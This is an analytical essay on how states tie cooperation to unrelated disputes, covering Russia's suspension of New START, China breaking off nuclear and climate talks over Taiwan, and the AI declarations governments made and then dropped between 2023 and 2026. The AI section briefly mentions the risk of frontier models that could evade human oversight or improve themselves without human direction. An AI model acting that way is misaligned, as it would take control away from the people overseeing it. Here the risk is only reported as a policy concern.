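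Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. They began discussing how to restart them in mid-2021, and the commission met for the last time that October, according to Defense News (2023). Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In August it used a clause on temporary exemptions to close its bases to inspectors, complaining that American restrictions on Russia kept its inspectors from working freely in the United States.

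The commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo in late November 2022. Russia called off the meeting a day before, saying only that the decision had been made "at the political level" (Bugos 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*). It then refused to set a new date, citing American words and actions over Ukraine. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet.

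Moscow answered on 8 February with the *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), which ruled out any concession, including a commission meeting, until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy" towards Russia. The ministry cited weapons deliveries to Ukraine and the stated Western aim of a "strategic defeat" for Russia there.

Putin announced the suspension on 21 February in his annual address to parliament. He said that the West wanted both to defeat Russia and to "sneak into our nuclear facilities", in the Reuters translation by Light and Auyezov (2023), *Putin's address to Russia's parliament*. He stressed that Russia was not withdrawing. Before Russia would resume its duties, he wanted Washington to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks. Both chambers approved the suspension the next day, whereas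 Yeltsin had spent years trying to get a treaty through the Duma.

The Foreign Ministry added a legal argument, accusing the United States of a material breach of the treaty and claiming a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine's parliament would use the second ground two years later to suspend the landmine convention. The ministry's statement also called arms control "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality". Washington took the opposite view, known as compartmentalisation. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said the United States was ready to discuss strategic arms at any time "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". In March his department told Moscow that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound by the treaty.

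### What stopped and what continued

Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits until the treaty expired and to continue announcing ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. But it stopped cooperating with the checks on those limits, and the United States withdrew its own cooperation in response.

| Part of the arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Limits of 1,550, 700 and 800 | Russia pledged to keep them, and the United States remained bound |
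| Inspections of bases | None after March 2020 |
| Declarations of totals twice a year | Both sides stopped in March 2023 |
| Notices of changes in the forces | Russia stopped on 28 February 2023, the United States on 1 June 2023 |
| Test-flight data | The two sides exchanged none in 2024 |
| Consultative commission | No meeting after October 2021 |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Russia pledged to continue them |

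The limits seem to have roughly held. In its January 2025 report, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the ceilings in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have slightly exceeded that number at times. It could not certify compliance, although it judged that the violations did not threaten American security. NTI, a Washington research organisation on nuclear threats, counts three such reports in a row. Moscow repeated its pledge in December 2024 and declined to discuss American doubts about it.

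The loss of verification also hurt the prospects of any later treaty in the Senate. In February 2023 three senior Democratic senators who supported arms control warned that Russia's compliance with New START would be critical when the Senate considered another agreement with Moscow. Russia's linking of New START to Ukraine had thus given senators a more ordinary reason to reject the next treaty, the concern that Russia might cheat.

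### How far the war explains the suspension

Several of Moscow's reasons for the suspension did concern weapons. When Russia ratified New START, it declared that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences, and Washington had since built them up. Moscow also accused the Americans of wrongly removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count by renaming them or converting them in ways that Russia could not check. This complaint may have some merit. Jeffrey Lewis, an American analyst, says that the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine by a method that looked fairly reversible (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, named American conduct under the treaty and American hostility as the two key reasons for the suspension (TASS, *Russia to remain compliant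 with New START to maintain strategic stability*).

These disputes were old, however, and Russia had agreed to a five-year extension in 2021 without settling them, so they can't explain why it stopped cooperating in 2022 and 2023. A week after the suspension, Ryabkov said it would stay in place until the Americans gave up their hostile policy, "primarily concerning the developments in Ukraine", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

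One Russian argument concerned both the weapons and the war. The Foreign Ministry said that Ukraine had attacked strategic bases covered by the treaty, with American help, and that Washington's request to inspect them was cynical. Those attacks did not cause Russia's initial refusal, because Ukraine's first reported strikes on the bomber airfields came in December 2022, after Russia had closed its bases to inspectors and cancelled the Cairo meeting. They may have hardened it, since a government at war has reason to keep its enemy's main supplier away from such airfields.

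The first two of the four questions set out at the beginning point to linkage, because the weapons and the balance had changed little since 2021, while the outside event was new and very large. The other two can't yet be answered. Russia's internal papers are closed, and the war was still going on in the summer of 2026, so it is not known whether inspections would return with peace. The case therefore stays unresolved under the strict rule, though linkage is by far the most likely cause.

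Russia stopped New START inspections but kept to the treaty's limits, and self-interest explains the choice. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in February 2023 that both strategic arsenals would roughly double if each country put as many warheads as possible on its existing missiles and bombers, and that the United States would end up with more. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), interpreted the suspension as an attempt to win concessions on Ukraine by threatening an arms race that would cost Russia more than the West. Dropping the limits would have invited that race. Dropping the inspections annoyed Washington and left it less certain about Russian forces, while doing Russia little harm. Carter could not penalize the Soviet Union with so little harm to his own side by withholding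 SALT II.

### The offer of one more year

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired. His proposal did not include inspections or data sharing. President Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government never formally replied. In January 2026 Trump said, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement.

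He was less clear about what he wanted in its place. In the same month he told the New York Times that it would be appropriate for China to take part, but that he would make a deal with Russia alone. His officials were firmer. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, who told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February that American policy had two priorities. The first was to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out and in which Russia has a large lead, and the second was to address the "breakout growth" of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied the same day that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage, and urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer.

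The case for accepting Russia's offer was that it required little of the United States and gave it more time. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, told a Senate committee two days before the treaty expired that Russia could sprint ahead in adding warheads to its missiles if Washington ignored the offer and began its own expansion. The case against was that nobody could check the limits any longer, and that a ceiling on American forces set with Russia alone took no account of China. But the offer was for a single year, during which the United States could have kept seeking a wider treaty, which weakens the second objection.

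The American refusal looks weapon-driven. The officials who explained it cited Chinese warheads, Russian tactical weapons and the size of the American force, and did not give Ukraine as a reason. It was hardly a reversal, since a friendly remark to a reporter barely counts as a declared position.

### Expiry and informal restraint

New START expired on 5 February 2026. That week American officials, including Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff and son-in-law Jared Kushner, met Russian officials in Abu Dhabi for talks on ending the war in Ukraine. Axios reported that the negotiators had also discussed an informal understanding to observe the treaty's limits for six months while arms talks resumed, and the Kremlin confirmed the discussions. Hours after the expiry, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. The Moscow Times (2026)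 reported that this followed progress in the Ukraine talks. For a few days, that progress seemed to be reviving arms control, as would be expected if the war had been holding it back.

On 11 February Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would stay within New START's limits for as long as the United States did. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, denied that any agreement existed. Both sides may be observing the limits anyway, much as they once did with SALT II. By late September there was no sign that either had deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

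That is weak reassurance, because satellite pictures would probably show extra launchers but would not show extra warheads on an existing missile. Lewis expected that American submarines might go back to sea with more warheads after servicing in port, and that the Russians would not know. He added that without agreed definitions, each government can decide for itself what counts as deployed.

### Two accounts of the blame

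Under President Joe Biden, the State Department held Russia solely responsible for the commission's failure to meet, and said that Russia's return to full compliance would be a critical step towards showing good faith in talks on a successor treaty. Trump instead faulted the treaty itself, which he called badly negotiated.

Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July 2026 that Washington had ignored a constructive proposal Russia made in September 2025 because it wanted a "free hand" to act from a position of strength, according to the state outlet Sputnik (*New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). He conceded that the Americans were not yet officially discussing more warheads. He also repeated Russia's accusation that the United States had removed launchers from the treaty count, but put the number at several dozen, whereas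 the Foreign Ministry had claimed more than 100 in 2023.

Each account is accurate about the other side. Russia ended verification over a war it had started, and for years it refused to discuss the treaty's problems. The United States rejected the only offer that would have kept a declared ceiling. Neither government could have saved New START itself, which had no extensions left. Replacing it would have required talks well before 2026, and for most of that time Moscow declined to hold them.

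### The state of talks in autumn 2026

By August 2026 the two countries had gone six months without limits or negotiations. The Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In September, during a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump called for three-way arms talks with Russia and China. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, replied that talks between Moscow and Washington should have begun "yesterday" and warned that they would be long and technical.

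On 20 October Peskov again called for renewed dialogue on strategic stability, but Ryabkov, whose ministry would have to conduct it, told reporters the same day that he saw none of the conditions needed for it (RIA Novosti's *Рябков* 2026). The two statements are compatible if Moscow wants to appear willing while it waits for better terms, but they may also reflect a real difference between the Kremlin and the ministry.

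The two governments also disagree about which countries should take part. On 16 November Matthew Whitaker, the American ambassador to NATO, said a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible, RIA Novosti reported. Peskov replied the next day that arms control was a matter for Russia and the United States. When Washington insists on including China, Moscow says that Britain and France must join too, so a demand from either side for a wider treaty tends to produce a counter-demand.

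On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Ryabkov said the next day that the meeting might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or among the three (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* 2026). According to Kommersant, he also said it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms were appearing. In 2023 he had made an end to American support for Ukraine a condition for talks, but he did not repeat it in his October and November remarks. In early December the Arms Control Association noted that negotiations had still not begun, and urged all five long-established nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while they worked out how to start them.

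## China stops nuclear talks with the United States over Taiwan, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, the month Russia closed its bases to American inspectors, China cut off a series of talks with Washington because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. She landed in Taipei on 2 August, the first Speaker to visit the island since 1997. China routinely objects to Taiwan's contacts with foreign governments, but this time it fired missiles over the island and held exercises in six zones off its coasts, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022).

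*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures that Beijing announced on 5 August. China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings under an agreement on military safety at sea. It suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal help in criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs. The list did not include trade or investment.

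American officials objected most strongly to China's suspension of climate talks. According to VOA, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the two countries should not "hold hostage" cooperation on global concerns, and that stopping the talks punished the whole world. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, said that "no country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences", Global News reported.

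Later that month China said Washington had to dispel the "negative influence" of Pelosi's visit before climate talks could resume, according to the Philippine news site Inquirer's *US must dispel Pelosi’s ‘negative influence’ before climate talks* (2022). Pelosi could not undo the trip, and China did not specify what else would meet its condition, so Beijing could decide when to end the penalty.

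These suspensions are almost certainly linkage, because nothing about the climate, the drug trade or the danger of collisions at sea had changed in the first week of August, and the ministry named Pelosi's visit in the title of its announcement.

### How the channels returned

The climate talks restarted first. Taylah Bland of the Asia Society, a New York policy institute, dates the thaw to Kerry's trip to Beijing in July 2023. China conceded nothing on its climate policy when the talks resumed. In *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*, Bland writes that during Kerry's visit Xi Jinping told a conference that China would set the pace of its own climate action and would never let others influence it.

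The military channels took longer to reopen. On 15 November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to resume communication between their armed forces, 15 months after China cut it. The two defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Dong Jun, met in Singapore the following May.

Both channels probably reopened because the two governments wanted to repair relations in general. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) describes them as trying to re-engage after a long estrangement, and lists several visits by senior officials before the two presidents met. The United States did not make a concession on Taiwan to reopen either channel. In August 2023, between Kerry's trip and the San Francisco summit, it offered Taiwan military financing for the first time.

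### One round of nuclear talks

The nuclear consultations of 6 November 2023 were part of the same thaw. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, met Mallory Stewart, an American assistant secretary of state, in Washington. It was the first such meeting since 2018. The Americans asked China to be more open about its arsenal. They also proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and find ways to avoid incidents in space.

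After the talks with China, a senior American official told Reuters, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them". In *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), China's Foreign Ministry stressed that dialogue had to rest on mutual respect, including respect for each side's sovereignty, a word that usually covers Taiwan in Chinese diplomacy. Nine days later, according to the White House, Biden and Xi agreed that their officials would continue consulting about arms control. China then abandoned this declared position.

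China stopped the talks quietly at first. In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to the American ideas, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 23 April 2024) reported that China had declined to hold further consultations. On 15 May Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that Beijing had refused a second meeting and had given no substantive answer to any of the three proposals.

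Lin Jian gave the Chinese Foreign Ministry's public reason only on 17 July, when a journalist asked about the American complaints. He said the Taiwan arms sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations. He said China was open to future talks, but that Washington would first have to respect China's core interests.

Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, answered that the Chinese approach "undermines strategic stability" and raised the risk of an arms race. According to VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States*, he also accused China of choosing not to manage dangers to both countries. Blinken and Kerry had made the same argument about the climate, that Beijing was damaging a common interest to make a point about a separate dispute. Washington's own record was less consistent than Miller implied, because it had broken off a strategic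 stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Was Taiwan the reason?

Sceptics can argue that Beijing never wanted these talks while it was building up its arsenal, and that the arms sales gave it a convenient excuse to refuse. The dates support this argument. Before Stewart's interview in April 2024, Washington had approved two packages of military electronics and support for Taiwan, worth $300 million and $75 million. Liang also lists $2 billion in military financing, which Congress approved that same month, and June approvals of $300 million in aircraft parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. The June sales cannot have caused the refusal, because American officials were already describing it in the spring.

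China also kept up other talks with the United States. On 14 May, the day before Jenkins testified, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss artificial intelligence. The defence ministers met two weeks later, with nuclear weapons on the agenda (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). Beijing had punished Washington across eight channels at once in 2022, but in 2024 it gave up only the one that dealt mainly with its nuclear forces.

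In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads and would have 1,000 by 2030. A country with a smaller arsenal has a particular reason to resist openness, because keeping its missiles' locations secret helps them survive a first strike.

China's build-up alone does not explain why it ignored the three American proposals, since none of them would have capped the number of Chinese warheads. China also had a proposal of its own, that the nuclear powers promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Washington had turned down a bilateral version in 1996, but Arms Control Today's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup* reports that in mid-2024 American officials said they would not "shy away" from talking about it. Beijing then did not take the chance to press its proposal, which suggests either that it was genuinely angry about Taiwan or that it had never expected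 much from the idea.

China has not always let Taiwan stop arms control talks. In November 1996, Warren Christopher, then secretary of state, visited Beijing to discuss nuclear exports and related matters. Qian Qichen, the Chinese foreign minister, told him that "massive sales of advanced weapons to Taiwan" worried China most. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Christopher in China for arms control discussions* (1996) says China still promised to write national rules on nuclear exports and was reportedly willing to consider joining the group of countries that coordinates such rules. China made much the same complaint about arms sales in 2024, but by then its nuclear programme was larger and, as its reaction to Pelosi's visit showed, it was willing to go further over Taiwan.

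Most of this evidence favours the sceptics. Beijing probably came to the November 2023 meeting because it wanted a smooth summit, and had little interest in a second round afterwards. Taiwan may have hardened the refusal, and it certainly gave China a reason it could state in public without discussing its missiles. But the case is unresolved under the strict rule, unlike the suspensions of 2022, because China's internal papers are closed and the bilateral consultations had not resumed by December 2026.

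### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was the first time the three countries' leaders had met in person. They issued a four-point joint text, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and limits on the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.

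The fourth point, on nuclear weapons, is two sentences long. In it the leaders repeated a Cold War formula, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed that phrase in 1985, and all five long-established nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine shortly afterwards, and China cut off its military talks with Washington seven months after the statement, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of restraint.

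The leaders set no date for the dialogue and named no officials to run it. They did not mention a hotline, launch notices or any other specific measure. They also announced no talks on limiting arsenals, although New START had expired that February and Trump had long wanted a three-way treaty. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin conceded the goals were not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level.

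In the declaration, the three leaders also committed themselves to "strategic stability", a term that the governments understand differently. In Washington it usually means lowering the risk of war between nuclear rivals. After Trump and Xi used the term at their Beijing summit in May 2026, Wang said that it included respect for China's core interests, and Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. Liu (2026) notes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. On the Chinese reading, an arms sale to Taiwan could itself count as a breach of strategic stability, so Beijing would not need to invoke a separate dispute.

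### Has China changed its terms?

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". The Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat China's traditional demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reported that he also called for crisis communication between the three powers. This resembles the hotline China had ignored three years earlier.

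This may be a change of position, but it is unconfirmed. On 16 October, a month before the summit, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", as reported in Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He plainly meant the United States, although Russia has more warheads. Sputnik reported that on the same day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said it would be unfair, unreasonable and impossible for China to join disarmament talks at this stage. The host may have left the demand for reductions out of his summit speech simply to be polite to his guests.

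Trump gave a different account on the morning of the summit. He told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they replied, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" If he reported this accurately, Beijing still wants large American cuts but has begun to treat them as a condition of a deal instead of a condition of talks. Kuramitsu put the American stock at roughly 3,800 warheads in 2023, so a cut of 2,000 would leave about 1,800, three times what China has now. Trump called the idea "a hard thing for me to do". No Chinese official has confirmed the offer.

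American and Chinese officials had also met quietly in 2026, before Shenzhen, on the sidelines of international conferences to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Beijing can accept such meetings more easily than formal consultations because it does not have to announce them or explain why it has returned to talks.

### A shared danger as leverage

American officials argued in 2022 and again in 2024 that some dangers were too serious to tie to the dispute over Taiwan. China rejected the argument both times. Both countries benefit from climate talks and from military contacts that prevent accidents, but that did not protect either, because a government can withhold something both sides need if it thinks the other side needs it more. Beijing seems to have judged in 2022 that Washington needed them more. Brzezinski had reasoned the same way about SALT.

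No treaty governed the climate talks or the arms control consultations, so China could stop them without notice. A state leaving the landmine convention, by contrast, must give six months' notice and explain its reasons. China suspended the climate talks three days after Pelosi landed in Taiwan, and it refused nuclear talks for months before giving a reason.

The dialogue promised in Shenzhen has no more protection than the earlier talks had, and arms sales to Taiwan may cause the next dispute. In January 2026 Congress gave preliminary approval to $14 billion in sales. In May Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that Trump had still not sent Congress the formal notification that would let the sales go ahead. According to the law firm Steptoe, Trump had described the pending package as a "negotiating chip" with China. This linkage by the American side may have made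 it easier for Xi to agree to a nuclear dialogue. But if Washington goes ahead with the sales, China could cite the same grievance it cited in 2024. At Shenzhen, Xi asked the other two leaders not to challenge one another's "red lines".

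## What governments have declared about AI since 2023, and what they took back

The international declarations on AI are as easy to abandon as the nuclear consultations that China broke off in 2024. Governments have endorsed several since 2023, but all are voluntary, and a government that changes its mind can decline to sign the next one. The United States and Britain both did so in Paris in February 2025, 15 months after Britain hosted the first summit.

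### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Britain, along with the European Union. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and develop policies that could differ from country to country, but they set no limit on any model and gave no country the right to inspect another's.

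On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group backed a statement on safety testing, together with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, so China did not reverse its position by not signing. The next day in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a broader statement. China did not sign that one either, although nearly all the other Bletchley countries did.

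The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the most specific promise in any of these summit texts. The ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. Their examples of severe risk were models that could help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. The Paris statement nine months later contained nothing about thresholds. Most of the ministers' governments signed it, so the promise seems to have lapsed without anyone renouncing it.

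Companies made firmer promises in Seoul than the ministers did. They promised to set limits on intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that several had still not published the safety plans they pledged to write.

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
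| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
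| The Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | 61 countries | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Coruña document on military AI, February 2026 | 45 countries | No | No | Yes |

### The American change of position

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three weeks later, Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).

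In the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories set broad priorities, such as narrowing digital divides and making AI sustainable "for people and the planet". They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, which UN members had agreed to in 2024. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not specifically address cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

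The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris text, the Law Gazette noted. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its language about inclusivity and diversity. Their conduct at the UN that autumn makes this believable. They accepted a resolution on cybersecurity but complained that references to gender and the UN's development goals, both of which appear in the Paris text, had "no place" in a report on the subject.

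Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) quotes Vance as wanting international regimes that would foster AI and not strangle it. The administration had hardened its position by September, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Arms Control Today's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN's 40-member scientific panel, AP (2026) reported.

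Kratsios (2026) made the fullest case for this policy in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He added that centralised management in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thought fear had left unrealised for decades. No one in Paris had proposed a central authority, but American diplomats at the UN described even a mild resolution as a first step towards one.

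At the same summit in New Delhi, the United States nevertheless endorsed a declaration with 89 other countries, including China and Russia. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and promises respect for national sovereignty. The signatories mostly "take note" of platforms, principles and playbooks for spreading the use of AI. IAPS points out that the text omits frontier AI and its risks, which the Bletchley and Seoul signatories had put at the centre. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. That seems right, but Washington had also refused a non-binding text in Paris, so the content must have mattered too.

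On the four questions, the American reversal does not look like linkage. AI was becoming more valuable to every country, yet most others kept signing declarations, so the technology alone cannot explain why Washington stopped. Its refusal came just after Trump's inauguration. Internal papers are closed, but the administration gave much the same reasons at home and abroad for more than a year. It signed again in New Delhi when it found the text harmless, and no dispute had to be settled first. A change of government and dislike of the text explain most of the reversal. Industrial interest reinforced both, since Kratsios used much of his New Delhi speech to promote American AI exports. Reagan disliked SALT II but kept observing it, whereas the Bletchley Declaration set no limits for a rival to observe in return.

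The administration has since partly reversed itself on domestic policy. In June 2026 Trump issued an order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice. The same president made both decisions, so a change of government cannot explain the reversal. The growing power of the models probably does. If so, it moved a sceptical government towards oversight within 18 months, though only oversight that the government runs itself.

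### Britain refuses, signs and proposes

Britain did not sign the Paris statement. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Officials denied that Britain was following Trump, saying "this isn't about the US".

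Some observers doubted the government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI research body, said it was hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would hit Britain, and the government was trying to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". If the tariffs influenced ministers, this was a linkage reversal, in which Britain withheld its signature on AI to protect its trade.

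Britain's complaint about security applies to the Paris text, which has far less on the subject than the Bletchley Declaration. But it applies even more to the New Delhi text, which Britain endorsed a year later, at the same time as the United States. A government that cared mainly about the wording would have had more reason to refuse in New Delhi. Britain was not simply copying the Americans, though, because that same month it backed the A Coruña document on military AI and the United States did not.

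Britain's latest proposal gives some support to the official explanation. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain had said the Paris declaration lacked this kind of practical detail. But a new prime minister made the proposal 21 months after Paris, when AI models were much stronger, so it is weak evidence of what his predecessor's officials were thinking.

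It is unclear why Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Dislike of the text and a wish to avoid trouble with Washington both fit the timing, and the papers that could show which explanation is right are closed. The refusal may not have been a full reversal. Britain had promised at Bletchley to sustain cooperation on frontier risks, and it could decline a statement that barely mentioned those risks without breaking that promise.

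### Military AI

Governments have made separate declarations about military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, the first of which was held in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" there, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). During the summit, the US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it agree, without legal obligation, that they should use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, more than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

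At the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, 61 of the 96 countries present signed a "blueprint for action", according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The United States signed, but China did not. Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, pointed reporters to Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative but did not explain the refusal, Fox News (2024) reported. Global Times (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, accused foreign media of having "hyped" the refusal.

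China refused to sign the Seoul blueprint two months after publicly blaming Taiwan arms sales for stopping the nuclear talks, so linkage is possible. But Beijing did not cite Taiwan this time, as it had in 2022 and July 2024, which counts somewhat against linkage. The blueprint was also more detailed than the earlier call. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* mentions a new point about keeping terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. China then signed the civilian statements in Paris and New Delhi, while dealing separately with Washington over chips and rare earths. It may have objected to promising more about its armed forces, or to a forum that others had designed. The case remains unresolved, but linkage is not the most likely explanation.

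The hosts of the REAIM summit in Seoul applied linkage to Russia, which they did not invite because it had invaded Ukraine. Russia had made no REAIM commitment that it could reverse, but its exclusion kept a country that was using AI in a major war out of the talks on military AI.

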